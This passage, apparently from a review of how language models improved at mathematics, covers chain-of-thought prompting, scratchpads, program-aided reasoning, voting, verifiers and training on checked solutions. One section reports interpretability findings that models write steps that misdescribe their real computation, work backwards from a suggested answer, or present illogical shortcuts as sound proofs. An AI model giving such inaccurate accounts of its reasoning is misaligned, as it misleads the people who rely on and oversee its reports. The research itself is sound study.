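MathPile's poor result is surprising because more than 85 percent of it comes from arXiv, and arXiv papers made up almost half of Minerva's training mix. To investigate, Shao and colleagues trained two models on a second corpus consisting entirely of arXiv papers. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 3.0 to 3.4 percent on MATH, while a 7-billion-parameter programming model fell from 12.5 to 11.1 percent. The larger model also got worse at writing proofs that a computer can check.

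One possible explanation is that research papers rarely solve school problems step by step, while forums and teaching websites often do. The tests in this experiment may also not measure the skills that papers improve. Shao and colleagues warn that they did not test papers combined with other text or on larger models, and they still drew 10 percent of DeepSeekMath-Base's training data from papers. If their finding applies to larger models, most of Minerva's gain came from its web pages.

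DeepSeekMath tested the popular idea that training on computer code improves reasoning. One copy of a small model trained on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, and then both trained on the same mathematics. The copy trained on code scored 15.3 percent on MATH and 21.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 14.4 and 19.1 percent for the other.

Shao and colleagues conclude that code helps with mathematical reasoning, but these differences are small, and the one on MATH could be due to chance. When they mixed code and mathematics instead of training on one after the other, the MATH score was 12.1 percent, lower than the 13.1 percent from mathematics alone. Code had a much clearer effect when the model could solve problems by writing a program, with training on code alone raising its MATH score from 2.3 to 10.0 percent.

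### Generated text and preparation for reinforcement learning

Mathematical text can also be generated. *MIND* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model to turn a small collection of mathematical text into conversations. A model trained on these conversations had accuracy in mathematics comparable to that of a model trained on DeepSeek's 120 billion tokens. The conversations are synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program or a model produces, as were the Mathematica exercises in AMPS. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues describe pretraining that combines carefully filtered text with synthetic examples. Results from model-written examples are harder to credit to the source text alone, because the model that writes them contributes knowledge from its own training.

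Mathematical pretraining also prepares a model for reinforcement learning, because the model produces more correct attempts to learn from. If all MATH problems were equally hard, the smallest PaLM would solve 21 percent of them at least once in 16 attempts, and the smallest Minerva would solve 91 percent. The problems vary in difficulty, so both figures are too high, but Minerva would still start with many more correct attempts.

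Pretraining may also limit what reinforcement learning can add. When Shao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their 7-billion-parameter model, the model answered correctly more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts did not grow.

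## What written-out steps and calculators contributed

In 2021, the largest GPT-2 model did worse on MATH when it wrote out a solution before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) reported the opposite for a far larger model. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9 percent on GSM8K when it answered at once and 56.9 percent when it wrote out its steps first. Only the examples in the prompt differed between the two tests.

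In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that writing out solutions would raise models' scores once mistakes in those solutions no longer led to further errors. They reasoned that a hard problem may need more processing than a model can do while producing a short answer.

### How a chain of thought works

A Transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. Producing one token takes about 2 × N operations for a model with N parameters, whether the token is easy or hard to predict. A model that must answer immediately therefore uses no more computation on a one-digit answer to an eight-step problem than on the answer to 2 + 2.

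Writing out steps lets a model do more computation in sequence. In a model with 100 layers, a direct answer can depend on a chain of at most 100 layers. If the model writes 40 tokens first, the chain can be up to 4,100 layers long, because each new token goes back in at the first layer. The steps also work as memory, since the model can refer back to results it has written down. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Show Your Work* that written steps can also keep small errors from building up, because the model has to settle on definite digits instead of carrying a number forward only as a pattern of activity inside the network.

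In one problem from Wei and colleagues' paper, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, and the model had to work out how many it had now. A model that answered at once gave 27. To answer correctly, it would have had to pick out three numbers, work out which to add and which to subtract, do two calculations and keep track of the first result, all before writing its first word. With steps, the model restated the facts, wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then wrote 3 + 6 = 9 and gave the correct answer. Predicting the token after each equals sign required only one calculation.

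### What theory adds

Theorists compare Transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that a Transformer resembles a circuit of fixed depth because it has the same number of layers however long the input is. Some problems seem to need a longer chain of operations as the input grows.

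Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations of any length. Assuming a widely held conjecture about circuits, they proved that a Transformer of fixed depth cannot answer all of these directly unless its size grows extremely fast with the length of the problem. A Transformer of fixed size can solve them if it writes out its steps.

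*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the benefit of written-out steps depends on how many the model may write. If the number can grow as a polynomial of the input length (n² or n³, for example), Transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). P contains every yes-or-no problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

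Models can also work through steps without writing them in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that run the same layers repeatedly and pass on internal states instead of text. In theory, such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

These proofs show what a Transformer could compute with ideal parameters, not what it learns in training. They also can't fully explain the gains on GSM8K, where problems take only two to eight steps. A model with dozens of layers should have enough depth to do that many calculations in one pass. A more likely explanation is that single steps are much easier to learn, since worked solutions in the training text show each one separately.

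### Scratchpads for long calculations

Nye and colleagues tested written-out steps on tasks with an exact procedure. They trained models on 100,000 addition problems using numbers with up to eight digits. One group of models was given only the problems and answers. The other was also given the schoolbook method, written out digit by digit with each carry, in what the researchers called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8.

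Models with a scratchpad could do the task above a certain size, while models without one failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size tested. On numbers with nine or ten digits, which neither group had seen in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

The researchers also asked models to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. A model with 137 billion parameters, given four examples, got 8.8 percent right when it answered directly and 20.1 percent when it worked out each term first. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 such problems, got 31.8 and 50.7 percent right, respectively.

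But scratchpads did not always help. When Nye and colleagues trained the largest model to predict the output of real Python programs, using only 374 programming tasks, it got 5 percent right with a scratchpad and 10 percent without. Extra training examples improved the scratchpad results considerably. The lower score with a scratchpad resembles the 2021 result on MATH, since in both cases the model could not yet write reliable steps.

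Another weakness is that a scratchpad grows with the calculation, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can have trouble using a very long one reliably.

### Steps without training

Wei and colleagues got models to write steps without training them to do so. They put eight word problems in the prompt, each with a short worked solution, and then asked a new question, which the model also answered in steps. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the answers.

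The effect on GSM8K depended heavily on the size of the model. The sizes of the GPT-3 versions are the researchers' best guess.

| Model | Parameters | Answer at once | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
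| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and most of them did worse than when they answered directly. The GPT-2 model that did worse on MATH in 2021 when it wrote out steps had only 1.5 billion parameters, which fits this pattern.

A simple calculation shows why the effect reverses. Suppose a problem takes four steps, all of which must be right, and a model that answers at once is right 5 percent of the time. Writing the steps helps only if the model gets each one right more than 47 percent of the time, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. With 45 percent accuracy per step, the model would score 4 percent, and with 87 percent it would score 57 percent, close to the scores of the smallest and largest PaLM models. The accuracy needed per step rises with the number of steps. On ten-step problems, a model would need about 77 percent per step just to match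 the 6.9 percent that GPT-2 scored on MATH without writing out steps.

The reliability of written-out steps depends on more than a model's size. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20 points from writing out steps, while LaMDA, an earlier Google model more than twice as large, gained 8. Training on worked solutions also helps. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the GSM8K solutions, and it scored 20.6 percent, compared with 5.2 percent when they trained it to give only the final answer.

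The gain from written-out steps also depends on the problem. On word problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1 percent with or without them. On MultiArith, a set of simple problems that need several operations, writing out steps raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that a model may not need examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, this raised the GSM8K score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Eight examples without steps raised it only to 15.6 percent, and eight with steps to 48.7 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing the steps rather than from seeing examples.

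The wording of the added phrase also mattered. On MultiArith, the model scored 17.7 percent with no added phrase, 57.5 percent with "Let's think" and 78.7 percent with "Let's think step by step." It scored 15.5 percent with "Abrakadabra!", so adding arbitrary text was not enough. One sentence can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the skill. It could have learned it from worked solutions in pretraining or from OpenAI's later training, whose data OpenAI did not fully disclose.

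### Arithmetic slips and wrong plans

A model that writes out its steps can still miscalculate. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues dealt with this by marking every calculation in their training solutions. The model learned to write the same marks, and whenever it did, a calculator filled in the result.

Wei and colleagues later measured how much calculators could help. They used a Python program to redo the arithmetic in the models' finished solutions and carry the corrected results forward. PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 56.9 to 58.6 percent, and the score of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, rose from 63.1 to 65.4 percent. The calculator corrected only about 4 percent of the problems PaLM had got wrong.

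To find out what else went wrong, the researchers read 50 of LaMDA's incorrect solutions:

- In 8 percent, the only problem was a slip in calculation. A question about 3 rose bushes, each with 25 roses with 8 thorns, led to 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, when the answer is 600.
- In 16 percent, the reasoning was sound but the model put a wrong number into an equation.
- In 22 percent, one step was missing.
- The other 54 percent had more serious faults, mostly from misunderstanding the question.

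One question the model misunderstood involves 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. The model subtracted 30 from 110 to get 80 silver coins, leaving 30 gold ones. Both subtractions are correct, so a calculator wouldn't have helped. The model should have set up an equation, which gives 40 silver coins and 70 gold.

Larger models made fewer mistakes of this kind. In one problem, a grocery order costs $40, a delivery company adds 25 percent and a $3 fee, and the customer adds a $4 tip. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM left out the tip and answered $53, while the largest PaLM got the right answer, $57. Wei and colleagues found that increasing the model's size fixed many errors caused by missing steps or misunderstandings.

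### From calculators to programs

In late 2022, two groups had models write a program instead of a worked solution. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) called their method *PAL*, for program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) called theirs *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. For the cafeteria problem, the program sets a variable called apples to 23, subtracts 20, adds 6 and prints the result. The computer does the arithmetic when it runs the program, so the model only has to set up the calculation.

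Gao and colleagues raised Codex's GSM8K score from 65.6 percent to 72.0 percent by having it write programs instead of ordinary written steps. This is a larger gain than Wei and colleagues got from adding a calculator to the same model. One likely reason is that a program names each quantity and stores its value, which should also prevent some of the wrong numbers in equations.

Programs can help even more on competition problems, because they can replace a clever idea with a search. One MATH problem asks how many three-digit numbers of the form ab5 are divisible by 3. The official solution goes through the possible sums of a and b, but a program can test all 90 numbers and count the 30 that work. This may explain why running code raised GPT-4's MATH score by about 27 points, far more than a calculator adds on GSM8K. But a program based on a misreading of the question will calculate the wrong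 thing, even if it makes no arithmetic errors.

Developers then trained models to combine prose and code. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) built *ToRA*, a family of models that reason in words, write a short program, read its output and continue. The 34-billion-parameter version scored 50.8 percent on MATH, compared with 42.5 percent for GPT-4 without code.

A similar model won the first progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a public competition for open models, in July 2024. A team from Numina and Hugging Face trained DeepSeekMath-Base first on written solutions and then on solutions that included Python. Their entry solved 29 of 50 hidden problems, choosing each answer by a vote over many attempts. Because the entry combined mathematical pretraining, written steps, code and voting, its score does not show how much the code contributed.

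By the end of 2024, models no longer needed to run code to get the best scores on MATH. With one written answer per problem, o1 scored higher than the version of GPT-4 that ran code, so its written steps had evidently become reliable enough to solve most high-school problems without code.

### Whether the steps really produce the answer

LaMDA scored 14.3 percent on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and 6.5 percent when it wrote no reasoning. Wei and colleagues ran two tests of whether the written steps helped the model reach its answer or only accompanied an answer it reached in some other way. In both, LaMDA scored about the same as it did without reasoning. It scored 6.1 percent when it gave its answer before its reasoning, and 6.4 percent when it replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation for the problem.

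The gain therefore depended on what the steps contained and on writing them before the answer. The test with dots is weaker evidence than the other test, because the rows of dots were shorter than a full solution and nobody had trained the model to use them. Dots also contain no intermediate results for later tokens to use.

Kojima and colleagues found that written-out steps could also introduce errors. Their model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept writing unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one.

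A written step can affect a model's answer without accurately describing how the model found it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, as in the schoolbook method.

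The same researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute internally, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out steps leading to 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate value that would give that answer. On an easier problem with a square root, the written steps matched the internal calculation. These are detailed case studies of one model, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

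Mismatches also occur on much harder mathematics. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition for university students. In some, the model had taken an illogical shortcut, such as treating a guess as proven, and presented the result as a sound argument.

Such cases do little to weaken the evidence that writing steps raises scores, because scores fall when the steps are missing or come after the answer. They give more reason to doubt that a high score shows sound reasoning. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions, they found faulty reasoning in only one or two, since it is hard to reach the right number by accident on a simple word problem. A model can more easily be right without a valid argument if it has seen similar competition problems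 or can guess the answer from a pattern.

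## What repeated attempts and checking contributed

A language model usually picks each token with some randomness, so it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3-8B attempt 128 MATH problems 10,000 times each. The model reached the right answer at least once on 126 of them, but a method that chose one answer per problem without seeing the answer key got only 53 right. How much repeated attempts help therefore depends heavily on how well a program can identify the correct ones.

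### From one attempt to many

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 99.4 percent. In the notation of pass@k, its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@100 is 99.4 percent. Anyone who had to submit a single answer would still have to pick one of the roughly five correct solutions from among about 95 wrong ones.

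A model that scores 5 percent on a test may always solve the same 5 percent of the problems and never solve the others, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one. Most models fall between this case and having an equal chance on every problem. If a model has a 10 percent chance on half of the problems and a 0.1 percent chance on the rest, its pass@1 is about 5 percent, its pass@100 is 55 percent, and its pass@1,000 is 82 percent.

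To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, N, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that a random set of k attempts includes at least one correct one is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 53 percent. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

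Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would give the right answer to almost every problem at least once in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues report that a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27 percent on MATH with one attempt to 57 percent with 10,000, and luck may partly explain that increase.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva was reaching right answers through faulty reasoning. The 62-billion-parameter version had a pass@256 of 84.5 percent on MATH, meaning that at least one of 256 attempts had the right answer on that share of problems. The researchers read solutions to problems on which voting had failed and only one attempt had the right answer, and estimated that 30 percent of these solutions had faulty reasoning. Excluding such cases, they put pass@256 at somewhat more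 than 68 percent, still far above the 43.4 percent that the same model scored by voting over 256 attempts.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose among several answers is to take the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions to each new problem and counted the final answers. The method needs no extra training or second model, and it raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

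In one example, PaLM had to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When it always chose the most likely next token, it subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

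Correct solutions agree on the answer even when they take different routes, while wrong ones often disagree. For a GSM8K problem about the weight of some schoolbooks, Cobbe and colleagues print three wrong solutions from their models, which give 13, 15 and 25 pounds instead of 17. But wrong solutions can also share a mistake. In another problem, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per hundred books. Two of the four printed solutions leave out the multiplication by 100 and give 18 books per school instead of 1,800.

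Whether voting helps depends on which answer is most likely. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a precise result. Let p₁ be the chance that one attempt gives the right answer and p_k the chance that it gives a particular wrong answer. If p₁ is the largest of these, the chance that a vote over N attempts goes wrong is at most the sum, over all the wrong answers, of

e^(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²)

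If the correct answer is the most likely one, the chance that a vote among N sampled answers is wrong falls exponentially towards zero as N grows. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* shows that if a wrong answer is the most likely one, the chance of a correct vote falls towards zero in the same way.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 20 percent of the time, with the rest spread across so many answers that none of them can win a vote. Choosing the most common answer is then right about 82 percent of the time with 40 attempts and about 99.8 percent with 400. If the right answer instead comes up 20 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent, the same method is right about 18 percent of the time with 40 attempts and about 0.2 percent with 400.

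*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting settles on the model's most probable answer, so the highest score voting can reach is the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Voting over 64 attempts raised Minerva's MATH score from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, and this limit explains why further attempts added little. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts on MATH, or 16 on GSM8K, gave 97 percent of the accuracy of a much larger vote.

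Majority voting over repeated attempts should correct arithmetic slips more easily than misreadings, because slips can produce many different wrong answers, while a question that a model tends to misread may produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the solution to which the model gave the highest probability. This helped much less than voting, because the model gave similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Agreement was more informative, since answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used to choose between two proofs.

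### Verifiers trained on final answers

A few months before that work on voting, Cobbe and colleagues had used a second model, the verifier, to choose among solutions:

1. They trained a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems, but only for two passes. With more training, its attempts became too alike.
2. This model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
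3. The verifier learned from these marks to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 new solutions, and the system submitted the one with the highest score from the verifier.

Adding a verifier to a 175-billion-parameter model raised its GSM8K score from 35 to 55 percent when the verifier was the same size, according to figures that Wang and colleagues quote. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of its own size slightly outscored the 175-billion-parameter model without one. Cobbe and colleagues therefore compare the gain from a verifier to the gain from making the model 30 times larger. Verifiers didn't help when the training set was small, probably because they memorised the correct answers instead of learning to recognise sound reasoning.

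*TinyGSM* (2023) got much better results with an even smaller model. The model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, scored 68.2 percent on GSM8K after training on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, and 81.5 percent with a verifier. The verifier therefore added about 13 points, compared with about 24 from the synthetic problems.

Giving a verifier more attempts to choose from does not always improve results. In Cobbe and colleagues' tests of the 6-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved rose up to 400 attempts per problem and then started to fall. They suggest that a longer search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher rating than any correct solution. At least one such attempt would appear in about 10 percent of searches with 100 attempts, 33 percent with 400 and 96 percent with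 3,200.

One remedy is to combine the two methods by choosing the most common answer among the highest-scoring solutions, so that one badly overrated solution can't decide the result. Counting only the top three to five solutions worked best with 100 attempts, while counting about 30 worked best with 3,200.

The verifiers may not have checked the mathematics very thoroughly. A large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on rough signs of quality.

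### Judging each step

Labelling training solutions by their final answers doesn't show where a mistake occurred, and it can count bad reasoning as correct. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to judge individual steps instead. They collected about 800,000 labels, each marking a step as correct, wrong or unclear, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

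The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, since the verifier must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a later simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did.

The new verifier estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, so a single doubtful step was enough to rule out an otherwise convincing one. If nine steps get 99 percent each and the tenth gets 20 percent, the solution scores 18 percent.

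Lightman and colleagues compared this step verifier with voting and with an outcome verifier, which is trained on final answers. All three methods chose from solutions by the same model, a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training. The researchers had included 4,500 of the MATH test problems in the training data, so they tested on the remaining 500. They also tested on questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, which came out after GPT-4's pretraining text was collected.

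| Test | Problems | Attempts | Step verifier | Outcome verifier | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 100 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 100 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 100 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 100 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |

The step verifier scored highest on every test. On MATH, its lead kept growing with more attempts, with no sign of the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400. The outcome verifier did worse than voting on all three AP exams, so a trained verifier does not always beat voting. These exams are small, though, and one question on the calculus exam is worth more than two percentage points.

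The comparison on MATH was not entirely fair, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier trained on about ten times as many, while the step verifier trained on solutions that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty and people had labelled. Lightman and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment, using the large step verifier instead of people to label solutions. They trained all the new verifiers on the same solutions, and the ones with step labels still did best. This is stronger evidence that the step labels themselves helped.

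Step labels should be especially useful on problems that a model rarely solves. Lightman and colleagues report that their verifier regularly found correct solutions to problems that the model solved only a few percent of the time, where a vote would usually fail. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final scores between step and outcome labels on school word problems. Lightman and colleagues think that study had too few step labels to show the benefit.

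### Step labels without people

Hiring people who can judge competition mathematics is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to label the steps of a solution automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the approach of Math-Shepherd, one of the first systems to do this. A model starts from a partial solution and finishes it several times. The share of these continuations that reach the known answer becomes the label for the last step of the partial solution. If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step but none do after the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake.

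Such a label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A sound step towards a difficult argument can get a low label because the model can't finish the argument, and a wrong step can get a high one if the model often notices the mistake or reaches the right number by luck. The method also shifts work from people to computers, since labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 partial solutions.

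According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that existing step verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models that were simply asked to criticise each step did better than these verifiers. Developers can also use verifiers to train a model, not just to choose among its answers, and verifier errors matter there too.

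### A larger model or more attempts

Repeated attempts let developers use less computation for training and more for answering. Writing 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter model of Cobbe and colleagues and checking them with an equally large verifier takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the 175-billion-parameter model. But if both models train on 300 billion tokens, training the small one takes about 3 × 10²³ fewer operations. With solutions of 100 tokens, the small model would have to answer about 1.5 billion questions before the extra computation for answering equalled that difference.

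Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B with Llama 3-70B using equal computation for answering, which gave the smaller model about nine attempts for each attempt by the larger one. The smaller model was always more likely to find at least one correct answer on GSM8K and MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests. Many contest problems may be so far beyond the smaller model that nine of its attempts are less likely to succeed than one by the larger model.

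These comparisons, however, assume that a correct answer is always selected if any attempt produces one. For Llama 3-8B on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting answers by voting and with trained verifiers, but over the same range the most improved method went only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, so almost all of the extra computation was wasted. With voting, a larger model can be the better choice even with the same amount of computation, because extra attempts do not change which answer the smaller model is most likely to give.

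Selection is much easier when a program can check each attempt directly, as proof checkers do in formal mathematics. On a set of real software problems, where tests show whether a repair works, an open DeepSeek model scored 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system with a single attempt had scored 43 percent.

Developers can also make each attempt longer. Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that extra computation for answering, if used well, can improve reasoning more than extra parameters. But the best balance between longer attempts and more of them depends on the difficulty of the problem, as Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) explain in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*

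### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

In October 2026, Hasan and colleagues proposed a reason some models benefit more than others from longer attempts. To prove something, a model must find a workable strategy and then carry it out. A new attempt gives it another chance to find a strategy but throws away any unfinished work.

They divide the computation into equal blocks. Let α be the chance of finding a strategy in any one block, and ε(m) the chance of completing the proof within m blocks, counting the block in which the model finds the strategy. The chance of success within K blocks is then

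s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) ε(K − k + 1)

where k, the block in which the model finds its strategy, runs from 1 to K. If one block is always enough to carry out a strategy, this becomes 1 − (1 − α)^K, the same as for K separate attempts, and it makes no difference how one divides the computation.

The result changes when a proof takes longer. Suppose α is 10 percent and carrying out a strategy always takes two blocks. With a total of eight blocks, eight one-block attempts can never succeed. At least one of four two-block attempts succeeds 34 percent of the time, and a single eight-block attempt succeeds 52 percent of the time.

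Hasan and colleagues tested four models on 57 olympiad problems, with three long runs per problem, each divided into blocks of 200,000 tokens. A run counted as a success if any attempt produced a valid proof, so the study, like pass@k, did not measure how hard it is to choose among attempts. To test how well models carry out a strategy, the researchers gave them a correct one in at most 25 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 162 of 171 runs within one block and 168 within eight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained much more from the extra blocks, rising from 113 successful runs within one block to 153 within eight.

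The researchers used these measurements and results from short attempts to predict how many of the 171 long runs without a hint would succeed. For Claude Opus 4.8, treating each block as a new attempt gave a typical error of 7.2 runs, and including the time to carry out a strategy reduced it to 2.9. For GPT-5.5, the simpler method was slightly better, with an error of 2.4 instead of 3.7, as one would expect if GPT-5.5 rarely needs more than one block to complete a proof.

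The evidence for the general theory is weaker. A hint from a reference solution may be easier or harder to follow than a strategy the model finds itself. The predictions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 were also sometimes far off. With four attempts of two blocks each, the method predicted 78.5 successes, but the model had 93. Another language model graded the proofs, although it agreed with a panel of olympiad medallists on 48 of the 50 they checked.

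Hasan and colleagues also used their estimates to decide, after each block, whether to continue an attempt or start again. This lost an average of 1.5 possible successes per decision point across all of a model's runs, compared with 2.1 for always restarting and 4.3 for always continuing.

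## What training on checked solutions contributed

Repeated attempts are of limited use when nobody can tell which one is correct. This is much less of a problem during training, because developers can use problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem, a program compares its final answers with the key, and further training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI credits for the jump from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024. DeepSeek later published a detailed account of a similar project, in which training on automatically checked answers raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

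### Training on the attempts that succeed

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model produce its own worked solutions. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the GSM8K training problems:

1. They showed the model a few worked examples and had it attempt every training problem step by step.
2. A program kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer.
3. They trained the original model on these solutions.
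4. They had the new model attempt all the problems again, and repeated the process until the scores stopped improving.

GPT-J scored 3.1 percent on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt and 5.8 percent after training on the final answers alone. After the loop of training on checked solutions, it scored 10.1 percent, although those solutions covered only a quarter of the training problems.

The loop stalls when the model can't solve any new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training set. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each failed problem and asked for a solution that led to it. They then removed the hint, so the training example looked as if the model had solved the problem unaided. On GSM8K, hints raised the score only to 10.7 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Hints helped much more with addition, where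 accuracy on two-digit numbers rose from less than 1 percent to 32 percent in one round.

GPT-J's low scores also show that the method depends heavily on the starting model. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak for the method to get started, even on addition. Human solutions were still better training material. Training on them had brought a GPT-3 model of about the same size to 20.6 percent, though the two set-ups differed in other ways.

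A related method, rejection sampling, takes many attempts at each problem from a fixed model and trains on the correct ones. Shao and colleagues compared this with a version that keeps taking new attempts from the model as it improves. The two did about equally well early in training, but the second did clearly better later, probably because old attempts reflect less accurately what the changed model gets right and wrong.

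Making a model's attempts more random can produce more correct answers, but Zelikman and colleagues found that it also led to more answers that were right despite wrong reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. On addition problems, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

### Generating more problems and solutions

Filtering produces new solutions but no new problems, so developers also used language models to expand the problem sets. For MetaMath, researchers had a model rewrite the GSM8K and MATH training problems in several ways and then trained Llama 2 on the larger set. Shao and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter version at 82.3 percent on GSM8K and 26.6 percent on MATH. DeepSeekMath-Instruct, their own model before reinforcement learning, had a tenth as many parameters but had been pretrained extensively on mathematics, and it scored 82.9 and 46.8 percent.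 Rewritten problems were therefore enough for a good score on school word problems but not on competition problems.

Other collections grew much larger. NuminaMath contains hundreds of thousands of problems with step-by-step solutions, many of them from competitions, and Nvidia's OpenMathInstruct contains millions of solutions written by open models. But *LIMO* (2025) reports that training on fewer examples gave substantially better results than training on NuminaMath. A plausible explanation is that a well-pretrained model has already learned most of the mathematics and mainly needs examples of how to use it in a long solution.

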